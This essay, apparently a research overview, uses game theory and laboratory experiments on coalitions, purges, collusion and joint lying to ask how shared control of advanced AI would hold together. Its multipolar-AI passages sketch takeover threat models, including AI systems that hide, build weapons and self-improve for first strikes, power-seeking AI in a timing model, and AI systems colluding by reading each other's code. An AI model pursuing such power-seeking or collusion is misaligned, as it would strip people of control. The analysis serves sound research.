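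The formula unrealistically treats everyone as equally willing to take risks. Suppose instead that 5% of people would resist whatever the risk. In a group of ten, the chance that nobody resists stays the same, because ordinary members count on the brave ones and resist less often themselves. That chance still peaks at just over 9%, in a group of 45. In larger groups ordinary members never resist, so the outcome depends on whether the group includes at least one brave person, which becomes more likely as the group grows. In a group of 100, the chance that nobody resists is only 0.6%. This may help to explain why, as *Let George Do It* observes, it is easy to find large groups that have overcome free-riding.

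*Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026), an article in *Rationality and Society*, examines a related failure in dictatorships, where dictators gather power at the expense of their elite supporters even when those supporters are able to resist. Free-riding is one possible explanation. If any of forty generals could rally the army against a power grab, each has a reason to wait for one of the others to do it.

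Earlier research assumed that elites coordinate more easily when a dictator shares more power with them. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that widely shared power may still fail to check a leader if the elites' interests conflict, because they cannot agree on when or how to challenge him. This complicates the case for varied membership, since members with little in common are less likely to want the same abuse but may also find it harder to unite against a leader.

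Leaders can also enlarge a ruling group with people who won't resist. In the 2026 interview, Kaire says that new industries such as AI may let a leader weaken established elites by bringing in allies who depend on the leader. He gives the example of China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies heads the new Central Science and Technology Commission, and where the state promotes AI firms aligned with Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. He does not think anyone yet knows how far this will go. In the volunteer's dilemma, such newcomers would lose a lot by resisting (a high c) and little if nobody resists (a low L), so they enlarge the group without making resistance much more likely.

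Requiring unanimity gives much better odds because members can resist without personal loss. A member with a veto only has to withhold consent, while an officer facing a coup may have to risk his life. A veto that exposes its holder to dismissal or arrest falls between the two. So whether widening the group helps depends heavily on how safely each new member can refuse. In a group of ten, cutting the personal loss for resisting from a tenth of L to a hundredth lowers the chance that nobody resists to 0.6%, as would a tenfold increase in the damage.

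### What a larger group would want

A group that never abuses its power could still use it badly. *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the long-run future would be best with about 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders, if any two of them differ as much as two people picked at random from everyone alive. The estimate assumes that some moral view is correct and that the value of a future rises in proportion to the resources devoted to it.

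In the main model, AI has made distant galaxies available, and the powerholders bid for them. Most of them want a good life near home and don't care much what happens further out. A few altruists, whom the essay calls "bodhisattvas", want to fill as much of space as possible with flourishing beings of many kinds. A few rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness. Since nobody else bids much for the distant galaxies, the altruists and rivals split them. With B altruists and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value.

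Suppose one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival. A group of 100 will probably contain neither, so the expected value is only about 1% of the maximum. It rises to 9% with 1,000 powerholders and 43% with 10,000, then levels off at 50% because expanding the group adds, on average, as many rivals as altruists. After that, adding more powerholders only makes the split more predictable.

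The number of powerholders at which the benefit levels off depends on how rare altruists are. The essay estimates this by multiplying three guesses: that 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to use most of their resources to do good, that 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and that 1% to 100% of those started from the right intuitions. The resulting share of altruists ranges from one person in four to one in a million. If rivals are about as rare as altruists, adding powerholders keeps helping until there are roughly 10⁵ or 10⁶. If rivals are much more common, the benefit stops earlier, and if they make up more than a tenth of the group, a few altruists achieve little.

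The essay then adds destroyers, any one of whom could ruin everything, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. This case resembles the bottom row of the table above, where one member can act alone. The essay's "wild guess" is that between one person in 10⁴ and one in 10⁸ is a destroyer, and it finds that adding powerholders then helps only until there are about 10,000 of them. It considers this danger fairly unlikely, since other powerholders could anticipate it and, for instance, refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable promise not to cause such a catastrophe.

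The essay acknowledges that its numbers are very sensitive to these guesses. If altruists and rivals are each one in 10,000, the best group size is about 5,500 when destroyers are equally common and about 50,000 when they are one in 100 million. If altruists and rivals are each one in a million, the best size rises from about 10,000 to 2.7 million as destroyers go from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. The essay's author suspects that the true optimum is higher than the models suggest, partly because they leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it.

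Most proposals for wider control over AI involve far smaller groups. If the one-in-10,000 estimate is right, a council of 100 has only a 1% chance of including an altruist. According to the essay, the main benefit at that scale would likely come from argument between equals. A lone ruler may be surrounded by people and AI systems that never disagree with him, while ten to a hundred powerholders with different ideologies could challenge one another. But they would have to talk to each other instead of surrounding themselves with admirers.

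According to the essay, increasing the number of powerholders to about 10,000 also makes it more likely that one of them will defend a rare but important moral idea. Outsiders could defend it too, but they might lack access to advanced AI, depend on the powerholders' goodwill or be ignored. The gain stops at about 10,000 because a group of that size would probably include someone willing to have AI search through every value system people have ever held, along with millions of new ones.

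A group of 10,000 officials from one party might be less varied than twenty people chosen by lot, so a government cannot use the range of 10⁴ to 10⁶ to decide how many seats to create. The model more firmly supports the claim that going from a handful of like-minded people to thousands of varied ones brings large gains under a wide range of assumptions, while going from millions to billions brings little. The essay concludes that preventing coups by small groups is particularly important compared with preventing more diffuse forms of power concentration, such as rising wealth inequality.

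### Goods that everyone values a little

Most people care slightly about strangers, and a large group may act on that concern even when its members would not do so alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public goods" for things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries.

Suppose each member values a dollar spent on outsiders at a thousandth of a dollar spent on himself. Acting alone, he keeps his dollar. But if 2,000 members can bind themselves to give a dollar each, he gives up $1 and outsiders get $2,000, which he values at $2, so he votes for the scheme. In general, a member who values a dollar spent on a shared good at a fraction m of a dollar spent on himself gains from such a deal once the group has more than 1/m members. *The value of moral diversity* gives a rough guess that m lies between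 one and a millionth, and so predicts that adding powerholders can keep bringing this kind of benefit until there are about a million of them. A group can therefore treat outsiders better as it grows, even if its new members are no kinder than the old ones.

Forethought gives an example with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person wants some ordinary comforts, cares a good deal about a private project (such as simulated copies of himself) and cares very slightly about something everyone values:

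| Who controls the money | Comforts | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | nearly all of it | $0 |
| Everyone, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone, acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In this example, people value private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so even a coordinated group of 4 billion would spend nothing on it.

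Widening the group can make matters worse if its members don't coordinate. A ruler who already has everything he wants may spend some money on good causes, whereas a hundred people with a hundredth of his wealth each will still have unmet wants. In one version of Forethought's model, for some parameter values, a single ruler spends about 1% on the shared good, a hundred people acting separately spend 0.01%, and the same hundred acting together spend 50%. Under some other assumptions about what people want, a single ruler spends more than even a coordinated group. If people always give away a fixed share of their income, as many seem to do today, neither coordination nor the number of powerholders makes any difference.

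Coordination is difficult because each person would most like everyone else to pay. Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. If everyone must sign, one refusal is enough to block the contract, and if only 90% must sign, each person is tempted to leave it to the others, much as in the volunteer's dilemma. Forethought therefore prefers broadly shared power together with a government that can tax people to pay for what they vote for, although people who do not value what the taxes fund must still pay them.

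The shared good that people agree to pursue might also be bad. Forethought mentions that they could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively. Nationalists may prefer a deal among a billion compatriots to one among everybody. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought grants that people with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but is not persuaded that this agreement or past moral progress is a good reason to expect future decision-makers to converge on the right values.

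### Equal weight or shares that follow power

All these models take the distribution of power as given, but the people who control advanced AI would have to negotiate it. Much of the debate about this concerns coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought for longer. The proposal requires someone to decide whose wishes count, and how much.

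Bargaining theory suggests that more powerful parties would get larger shares. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a bargaining solution. When the parties can divide the gains freely, it gives each of them what it could get without a deal, plus an equal share of whatever the deal adds. For example, a superpower, an AI company and a smaller country might be dividing resources worth 100. Without a deal, they would fight, which would destroy 60 and leave them with 30, 10 and 0. A deal saves that 60, so each gets 20 more, for totals of 50, 30 and 20. If a fight would leave all three with nothing, each gets a third. The shares are then equal per negotiator rather than per person, so a company with a few thousand employees would receive as much as a country of a billion people.

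Supporters of equal weight for every person reply that a deal also needs a principle everyone can recognise. "One person, one vote" is simple and familiar, and checking that an AI's instructions follow it is easier than checking that they follow a complicated formula. Once some negotiators ask for extra weight, others will too, and disagreement over the formula could set off a race to build the AI first. A race could harm everybody far more than accepting a somewhat smaller share would. People with little power can also unite behind the principle.

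Sceptics think a few powerful people, some speaking for nations, are much more likely to settle on an improvised division. They know of no negotiation that gave equal weight to everyone on Earth, and even most democracies do not count every voter's preferences equally. They add that governments rarely hold referendums on major decisions, including the use of nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison is weak, because a government under attack may have only minutes to respond, while a choice about an AI's values need not be so hurried.

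A more serious objection is that democracies gave ordinary people influence partly because their work was valuable, and AI may remove that reason. The sceptics probably predict the outcome better. Nash's bargaining solution shows why a strong party would resist giving each person equal weight, and a simple principle can change that party's mind only if it fears the fight that would otherwise follow. But the supporters' argument is partly about what people should demand, and a refusal by powerful negotiators would not make it wrong.

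Those without a seat depend on the concern of those who have one. In an equal-weight arrangement, animals would have no votes, but people who cared about them could use some of their own influence to protect them. Defenders of giving votes only to humans say this reflects the need to cooperate, because humans, unlike animals, can build or obstruct such a project. The same reasoning could exclude most humans once AI does the work of soldiers and other workers.

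## Models of whether a larger group would hold together

If a hundred people share control of the most capable AI systems equally, each is entitled to 1% of what those systems produce. Fifty-one of them could nearly double their shares by expelling the other 49. A large group protects outsiders only if something stops its members from doing this, and game theorists have studied what might stop them.

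### Dividing a prize by majority vote

Suppose that A, B and C must divide $90, and any two of them can impose a division on the third. If A and B take $45 each, C can offer A $50 and keep $40, leaving B with nothing. B can then offer C an even split, and the bargaining can go on forever. No division is stable, because whenever one person receives something, the other two can take it and share it between themselves. Even if each person has $30, any two can agree to take $45 each.

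In 1962 the political scientist William Riker used games of this kind to argue that people form coalitions just big enough to win a vote, which he called minimum winning coalitions. If the prize is fixed, every extra member reduces what the others get. For example, if three parties have 40, 35 and 25 seats, any two of them have a majority. If coalition partners share the benefits of office in proportion to their seats, the party with 35 seats would get 47% in a coalition with the largest party but 58% with the smallest. The smallest party also does better with the middle one, so the largest party ends up in opposition.

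By the same reasoning, a group that can expel its own members would keep shrinking. In a group of 100, 51 members have a reason to expel the other 49. The remaining 51 then have the same reason to shrink the group to 26, then to 14, 8, 5, 3 and 2. But anyone who foresaw this would hesitate to join the first purge, since 49 of the 51 people who carried it out would later be purged themselves.

Other political scientists think Riker claimed too much. Hardin argues in *Hollow Victory* that the proof works only for a very restricted class of games. *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions* (Frohlich 1975) identifies these as games in which those left out have no reason to form coalitions among themselves. Governments shut out of a pact over advanced AI would have an obvious reason to form a coalition of their own. Riker's argument also assumes that a purge does not shrink the prize, which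 would be false if the losers took their engineers and data centres with them.

### Purges among people who look ahead

The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, model a ruling group whose members do foresee later purges. Each member i has an amount of power γᵢ, such as soldiers or, in a group that controls AI, computing capacity. The power of any set of members is the sum of their individual powers. A subgroup Y can remove everyone else from a group X if it has more than a fixed share α of the group's total power:

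γ(Y) > α × γ(X), where α is at least 1/2

α is 1/2 under majority rule and 2/3 under a two-thirds rule. Members cannot make binding promises about how they will divide resources or whether they will remove each other later. Each wants to be in the final group and to hold as large a share of its total power as possible. Removed members cannot return, and each round of removals leaves the members who take part slightly worse off.

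In the game, a randomly chosen member proposes a list of who stays. The people on the list vote in turn, and those left off count as voting against. If the supporters have enough power, everyone off the list is removed and the smaller group starts again. If they don't, another member makes a proposal. The group becomes final once every member has made a proposal and none has passed.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this game always ends with the same final group, whatever the order of proposals and votes, as long as no two sets of members have exactly equal power. To find that group, one works up from the smallest sets:

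1. A single person is self-enforcing, because nobody is left to remove.
2. A larger group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to remove the others and self-enforcing itself.
3. If it does contain such smaller groups, the one with the least total power takes over, because its members' shares are largest there.

In a group of three members with powers 3, 4 and 5, under majority rule, a subgroup needs more than 6 of the total 12 to remove the rest. Any two members have enough power to do this, but no single member does. If the members with 3 and 4 expelled the member with 5, the member with 4 would hold more than half of the remaining power and could then expel the member with 3. The member with 3 therefore refuses to join the plot. The weaker partner in each of the other pairs refuses for the same reason, so all three members stay.

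If a newcomer with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22 and expelling anyone takes more than 11, so he cannot do it alone. He could offer to join any two of the others in expelling the third, but they refuse because he is stronger than any two of them together and could expel them both once the third was gone. The original three have a combined power of 12 and already know that they are safe with each other, so they expel him.

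A member can therefore lose his place by becoming stronger. In another of the paper's examples, five members have powers 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, and the final group consists of the members with 2, 20 and 21. If the strongest member's power rises from 21 to 40 and nothing else changes, the final group becomes the members with 10, 15 and 20, without him. A country that almost doubled its computing capacity might lose its seat in the same way. That would give members a reason to limit their own growth, unless they could grow past half of the total before the others reacted.

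Acemoglu and colleagues use a group of five members with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20 to interpret Stalin's Politburo. The five hold together, but if the member with power 20 dies, the three weakest remove the member with power 10. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the removed member to Lavrentiy Beria, whose colleagues overthrew him four months after Stalin's death. The comparison illustrates the model but does not test it, because nobody measured these men's power and the economists chose numbers that fit the events.

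### Which sizes are stable

If all members have nearly the same power, stability depends only on how many of them there are. Under majority rule:

- One person is stable. Two are not, because the slightly stronger one has just over half of the power.
- Three are stable, because no one has a majority and no pair would last.
- Four, five and six are not, because three of the members can have a majority and would be safe with each other afterwards.
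- Seven are stable. It takes at least four to expel anyone, and a group of four, five or six would itself break up.

Each stable size is twice the previous one plus one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. In general, a group is stable if no smaller stable group within it is strong enough to expel the rest. The next stable size after k is therefore the whole-number part of k/α, plus 1, as Acemoglu and colleagues also prove. Under a two-thirds rule, the first stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. The table extends the calculation to other thresholds and to a group of a hundred.

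| Power needed to expel the others | Stable sizes up to 20 | What a group of 100 shrinks to |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 1, 3, 7, 15 | 63 |
| More than two-thirds | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17 | 92 |
| More than three-quarters | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 19 | 85 |
| More than nine-tenths | 1 to 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 | 92 |

This is a problem for anyone who wants to widen a group one member at a time. If a stable group of seven under majority rule admits an eighth member of similar power, any seven of the eight can expel the remaining one and will then be safe from each other. They will expel whoever is slightly stronger than the rest, who may not be the newcomer, because removing that person leaves the others with the largest shares.

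This problem can arise even when members are not nearly equal in power. Under majority rule, adding one person to any self-enforcing group makes it unstable. The existing members can expel a newcomer who is weaker than all of them combined and remain self-enforcing, while a newcomer who is stronger than all of them combined can expel them. Merging two stable groups also fails, because the stronger group could expel the other. If the United States and China each had a stable council of seven, a joint council of fourteen would break up. To expand and remain stable, a council of seven near-equal members would have to add eight members at once.

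A stricter threshold does not always protect more members. Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and expelling someone takes 58% of the group's power instead of half. The member with 4 would have only 57% of the power in a pair with the member with 3, so it could no longer expel that member once the two were alone. Together they have just over 58% of the whole group's power, so they expel the member with 5. The higher threshold makes it safer for them to do this because it also protects them from each other afterward. This is also why a group of a hundred loses more members under a three-quarters rule than under a two-thirds rule. If removing anyone requires everyone's agreement, a group of any size is stable.

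The exact sizes matter less than they seem to, because they depend on tiny differences in power. If two members have exactly equal power, neither can expel the other, so a pair is stable. A group of three then breaks up, since any two members can expel the third and be safe from each other. The stable sizes under majority rule become 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so a group of seven is not stable. Nobody could measure the influence of governments or AI companies precisely enough to know which series applied. The calculation would also have to start again with fourteen members if two of fifteen secretly acted as one. The model supports the more general point that a new member changes which plots would succeed, even if that member has no wish to plot against anyone.

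*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, makes the testable prediction that three-person juntas are more common than two-person ones.

### How far ahead members look

The economist Gordon Tullock conjectured that juntas tend to give way to one-man rule. In a later paper, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin conclude instead that fairly large juntas can last if their members care enough about the future. Such members are reluctant to help expel a colleague because they have no guarantee against being expelled next.

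In the group with powers 3, 4 and 5, the outcome can depend on how patient the weakest member is. If members share income in proportion to their power, he gets 25% every year. If he helps to expel the strongest, his share rises to 43%, but his remaining partner then expels him. If that happens a year later, he would have earned more by the end of the second year by staying loyal. But he might still take the larger share now if he were old, or expected to lose his place soon anyway. His partner would then rule alone, as Tullock expected.

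Advanced AI could make even patient people behave like this. If whoever controls the systems next year can keep power permanently, a member has no later years in the group to look forward to. A member might also wrongly believe that he will end up in power. In the model, everyone knows everyone else's power and draws the right conclusions, but real conspirators often overrate themselves.

### Why a leader might want a council that can depose him

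A leader also needs supporters who believe his promises. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models rivals for control of an island. Each leader recruits captains to fight for him and promises them an income if he wins. After winning, he doesn't need them until the next challenger arrives, so he is tempted not to pay. Captains who expect this will not fight for him.

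Whether the captains can trust the ruler depends on what happens if he cheats one of them. Under an absolute ruler, only the cheated captain finds out, so only he stops fighting for the ruler. If the captains meet regularly at a court, the others will hear about it too, and may suspect it even if a captain is just absent without explanation. In what Myerson calls a weak court, the captains can then abandon the ruler only when the next challenger comes. In a strong court, the ruler falls as soon as they lose confidence in him.

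In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields an income of 90 per unit of time, which can be thought of as a year. Challengers arrive about once in five years, and each battle costs a captain 5. When all rivals have strong courts, each leader recruits 30 captains and pays each of them 2.5 a year, a total of 83% of the income. The expected value of an honest ruler's position is then 100. If he stopped paying his captains and kept everything until the next challenger arrived, he would expect 360.

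With a weak court, he would choose the 360. The captains know this, so he cannot recruit anyone against rivals with 30 captains. With a strong court, he would lose everything by cheating, so he pays, and the captains can believe his promise. A leader with a weak court can raise an army only against rivals with at most 16 captains, and an absolute leader only against rivals with at most 12. Granting others the power to depose him therefore helps a leader win power, so he has a selfish reason to do it.

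Equal sharing makes a group less willing to grow. A single leader can pay a new captain just enough to make fighting worthwhile, but equal partners must give every newcomer a full share. In the same example, rival groups of equal partners settle at 18 members instead of 30. The difference grows when challenges are rare. If challengers came only once in twenty years, partners would always want their group to be smaller than its rivals. A group of decision-makers that felt secure might therefore resist adding members even if its current members got along well.

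For the same reason that Myerson's leader accepts a strong court, the head of an AI company who needs investors, engineers and a friendly government might accept a board that can dismiss him. But the board protects its members only while it can still remove him. If robots obeyed him and nobody else, his supporters could still complain to each other, but he would no longer need them to fight for him. So it matters a great deal whether the supporters secure real control over the systems while he still needs them and they can bargain.

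### When one member gains by betraying the rest

A member might also try to take everything alone. The condition below is only an illustration and leaves out most of what would matter in a real plot.

Each of n members is entitled to 1/n of a prize. One of them can make a bid for the whole prize that succeeds with probability q, and if it fails he gets nothing. Keeping his share is worth 1/n of the prize, and the bid is worth q times the prize on average, so he gains from trying if

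q > 1/n

If members share a prize equally, one who would lose his share by failing to seize the whole prize needs a better than 20% chance of success to gain from trying in a group of five, but only a little over 1% in a group of a hundred. He has less to lose in the larger group because his share is smaller. A larger group may also make a bid less likely to succeed, because there are more people to overcome, but a group twenty times as large would have to make success twenty times less likely to keep the temptation the same. A faction of k members in a group of n holds k/n of the prize between them, so it needs a chance above k/n. Ten conspirators out of a hundred would need better than 10%.

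These figures assume that a hundred times the wealth is a hundred times as good, which is false for most people. If the value of wealth instead rises with its square root, a hundred times the wealth is only ten times as good. The condition then becomes q > 1/√n, so a member of a group of a hundred needs a 1 in 10 chance of success instead of 1 in 100. A member whose 1% share gave him 99% of the satisfaction he could get from the whole prize would bid for all of it only if he were almost certain to succeed.

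But for a member with ambitions as large as filling distant galaxies, twice the resources may be twice as good, so he might gamble on odds of slightly better than 1 in 100 even in a rich group. Such members could include the altruists whom *The value of moral diversity* identifies as the most important to include in a larger group.

Punishment discourages everyone from plotting. If a plotter who fails loses his share plus the equivalent of a tenth of the whole prize, a member of a group of a hundred again needs a 10% chance of success to make plotting worthwhile, even if wealth has no diminishing returns. If he loses his share plus the equivalent of the whole prize, he needs just over 50%. But somebody has to carry out the punishment, and each member may prefer to leave that to others, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

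### When power shifts quickly

A group can break up even if none of its members is greedy. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why rational states would ever fight, when war destroys things they could have divided. He argues that the lack of anything to prevent them from using force is not a sufficient explanation. One of his explanations is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one side could later profit by breaking it.

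Suppose two members, A and B, share an income of $100 million a year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes all the income from then on, but the damage reduces it to $80 million a year. A would win today with probability 0.8, so fighting now is worth 0.8 × 80 × 10 = $640 million to A. From next year B will be stronger and would win with probability 0.8. B could then expect $64 million a year from a fight and would accept no less, which leaves at most $36 million a year for A. Even if A takes all the income this year, waiting is worth at most 100 + 9 × 36 = $424 million. So A attacks now, and the fight destroys $200 million of income over the ten years.

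Both would do better with a deal that gave A $70 million a year and B $30 million, since A can expect only $64 million a year from a fight and B only $16 million. B can sincerely promise this today but will have no reason to keep the promise next year. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the weaker side has to promise at least as much as the stronger side could secure by using its power now, and that a large enough shift in power makes breaking that promise irresistible. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.76, the threat of war would still guarantee A about $61 million a year, and B could prevent an attack by giving A the first year's income. Powell (2004) finds the same mechanism behind revolutions, civil wars and high public debt in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, and gives a general condition under which large, rapid shifts in power make every possible outcome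 wasteful.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. Davidson and colleagues think automating AI research could lead to a burst of progress. This makes pre-emptive war more plausible, since a rival who saw the burst coming might attack a leader who had done nothing hostile. A larger group offers more occasions for such an attack, because five members form only ten pairs while a hundred form 4,950, and a sudden gain by one member can alarm all the others.

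B could also agree to stay weak. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) points out that rising states often reassure the other side by limiting their own future strength, creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. Members of a deciding group might similarly accept a limit on computing capacity. But a better algorithm may leave no visible evidence for a rival to detect, whereas an army crossing a demilitarised zone is easy to see.

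### A hundred holders of advanced AI

Pessimists think that if a hundred governments, companies and rich individuals each had an AI system that obeyed them and could improve itself, the arrangement would last a few years at most. Any holder could tell its system to hide, build factories out of sight, make itself smarter and develop new weapons. Pessimists expect attack to be easier than defence, since destroying things is usually easier than building things that survive. They also think a clever attacker could hide its responsibility or set two rivals against each other. Each holder would then fear that another was preparing to strike, and whoever struck first would probably win. Nuclear deterrence has worked so far, but with only nine countries. On this view, a few governments with advanced AI might keep the peace for a while, but not indefinitely.

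Others expect a balance of power. If no holder has more than a fifth of the total power, an attacker's opponents together have at least four times its strength, and each additional holder adds another opponent. The holders' AI systems might also predict the winner of a war accurately enough that weaker parties would give way without fighting. But 99 opponents deter an attacker only if they can identify it, are willing to act, and survive its first strike.

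Critics also argue that the pessimists' position may be inconsistent. If a first strike is so effective, the first party to develop such AI could have used one to stop everyone else, and there would never be a hundred holders. If a strike was not effective enough then, it is unclear why it would be effective against a hundred armed rivals. The pessimists reply that a strike might be possible but bloody, and that the first holder might hold back until the danger had grown. This reply resolves the inconsistency, but the outcome then depends on how far technology favours the attacker, and no one knows how future weapons will affect this.

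The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein divide that question into three lengths of time: how long the leader takes to prepare an attack, how long a follower takes to prepare a defence, and how far the follower lags behind. The leader ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the follower survives if its defence is ready before the leader's attack. If the attack takes 30 days, the defence takes 3 and the follower is 15 days behind, the defence is ready on day 18 and the follower survives. If the attack takes 6 days and the follower is 60 days behind, the attack comes long before the defence is ready. With modest uncertainty about these times, the chance that only one party survives is about 0.3% in the first case and almost 100% in the second. The model concerns AI systems that seek power for themselves, but the timing would be the same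 for obedient systems with human owners.

They tentatively consider a world with several powerful systems safer, yet argue provisionally that both the lag and the defence time are likely to exceed the attack time. In cyber conflict, an attacker who finds one flaw can get in unless the defender has found the same one. That advantage may disappear as both sides invest more, because a defender with enough resources can find and repair nearly all the flaws. A lag of months would still matter more than either effect. Among a hundred holders, the last could be years behind the first, and there would be no balance of power if three of them could defeat all the rest.

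Another reply is that the holders would merge. War wastes resources, so there is always some agreement they would all prefer to fighting, and they could instruct their systems to pursue a weighted mixture of everyone's aims. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that favours spreading AI among many parties, mentions the idea that AI systems able to read each other's code could cooperate where people would be too suspicious. It does not deny that individual holders might keep attempting takeovers, but points out that concentration can also provoke violence, because rivals might attack a project that seemed about to take control of the world.

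A merger has to give each party at least what it could expect from a war. If a war would leave 40 of the holders with nothing, they have little to bargain with, and the others might prefer to remove them. A holder who cares mostly about the distant future may also see little harm in fighting, since a ruined decade is short compared with millions of years of control. A merger therefore seems most likely between parties of similar strength who expect a war to harm them badly, and such parties could also keep a balance of power without merging.

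### Whether today's allies will still matter

The disagreement is mostly about whether members will continue to need each other. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the weaker conspirator refuses to join a purge because he expects another to follow. In Myerson's model, the ruler keeps his promises because his captains can overthrow him. A balance of power works because the remaining parties can still hurt an aggressor. A decisive lead for one member would remove all of these reasons for restraint. If members believe that one of them will soon have such a lead, the commitment problem gives the others a reason to act before then.

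Whether binding promises would help depends on the model. They would solve the problem between A and B, because B could guarantee A's $70 million. But they would break up the group with powers 3, 4 and 5, because the members with 3 and 4 could bind themselves not to betray each other and then safely expel the member with 5. A technology that made promises binding would therefore help a large group only if all its members could use it to bind the whole group before some of them used it to make a private deal.

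## Experiments on human groups and on AI systems

A group that cooperates badly is less dangerous to outsiders, but it is also worse at keeping its own agreements. Economists have studied both effects in laboratory markets, where volunteers, many of them students, play rival sellers for real money. Each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The sellers earn the most together if they all limit output, which raises the price for buyers, but any one of them can temporarily earn more by producing more than its share. Economists call it collusion when sellers limit output together, and tacit collusion when they do so without talking to each other.

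### Sellers who can and cannot talk

When sellers cannot communicate, each additional seller makes collusion harder. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and ran two more with 368 participants. They found less tacit collusion among three sellers than between two, and still less among four. In the classic experiment on this question, *Two are few and four are many* (2004) by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, pairs of sellers colluded to some extent, while groups of four or more produced about as much as self-interested sellers would in theory, or more. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several other experiments with a similar pattern.

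In theory, collusion is harder to sustain in larger groups because each seller has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose. In one standard market, if sellers respond to cheating by competing from then on, two sellers can sustain full collusion when each values the next round's profit at 53% or more of this round's. Six sellers need 67%. Long practice does not seem to help larger groups collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let sellers play for 1,200 rounds, pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four did so permanently.

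Members of a council in charge of AI would talk to each other, however, and communication changes the result. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, put 180 participants into markets of two, four or six sellers who stayed together for 24 rounds. In half of the markets, the sellers could type messages to each other for a minute in the first round and for 30 seconds in each later round. Their agreements were not binding. The table shows profits as a share of what the group could have earned by colluding perfectly, and how often groups did so.

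| Sellers | Profit without messages | Profit with messages | Perfect collusion without messages | Perfect collusion with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 99% | 23% | 63% |
| 4 | 63% | 97% | 0% | 67% |
| 6 | 40% | 94% | 0% | 49% |

When six sellers could not communicate, they earned less than the 49% of maximum profit that theory predicts for self-interested sellers. When they could type messages to each other for half a minute per round, their profits rose most of the way to those of a perfect cartel. Among sellers who could communicate, the number of sellers had no statistically significant effect on how much they produced. But there were only six to nine markets of each kind, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline in collusion as the number of sellers grew.

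The messages suggest how the larger groups managed it. Sellers in groups of four wrote "12" more than any other word, which is roughly the output per seller that maximises joint profit. Groups of four and six used words like "everyone" and "all" more than pairs did. In groups of six, sellers also often named each other by their on-screen letters. Fonseca and colleagues suspect that these sellers were scolding those who had broken the agreement.

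Talking does less to keep sellers cooperating in markets where one cheat can do more damage. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which sellers set prices instead of quantities, in groups of two, four, six or eight. Messages raised profits in groups of every size, and medium-sized groups gained the most. But cooperation broke down as the number of sellers grew, even when they could talk. A seller who undercuts the others in this market leaves them with no profit for the round, whereas sellers who keep the agreement in the quantity market still earn something when another one cheats.

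Shared control of AI could resemble either market, depending on how much a member can gain by cheating. If a member quietly uses 5% more computing power than the agreement allows, the harm is limited, and the others can complain and carry on. If a member breaks away and gains a decisive lead, the others are left with nothing and have no later chance to punish it. The experiments suggest that a group of six can keep an unenforced agreement when cheating does limited harm, but would struggle when it could give one member a decisive lead. They also suggest that six members who can talk to each other may cooperate against the public about as well as two. Competition authorities forbid rivals to discuss prices for this reason, but no one could impose a similar rule on a governing council.

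### Partners who lie together

Buyers in these markets pay more, but sellers who hold back break no rule of the game. Other experiments test whether people will cheat together. In a game devised by Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi, one player rolls a die in private and reports a number to a partner, who then rolls another die in private and also reports a number. Nobody checks the reports against the dice. If the reported numbers match, each player receives that many euros, and otherwise neither receives anything.

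*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 sets of results on joint lying, with 10,923 participants. Among the 2,716 people who played versions of the dice game in which both players earned the same, the second player claimed a match 52% of the time on average, compared with the 17% expected from honest players. Pairs claimed a double six, the best-paid result, in 28% of rounds, ten times as often as expected by chance. In Weisel and Shalvi's original experiment, pairs claimed an average of 16.3 matches in 20 rounds, or about 82%, according to Pacific Standard's *When Cooperation Leads to Corruption*. The later studies confirm that partners lie together, though on average less than the first pairs did.

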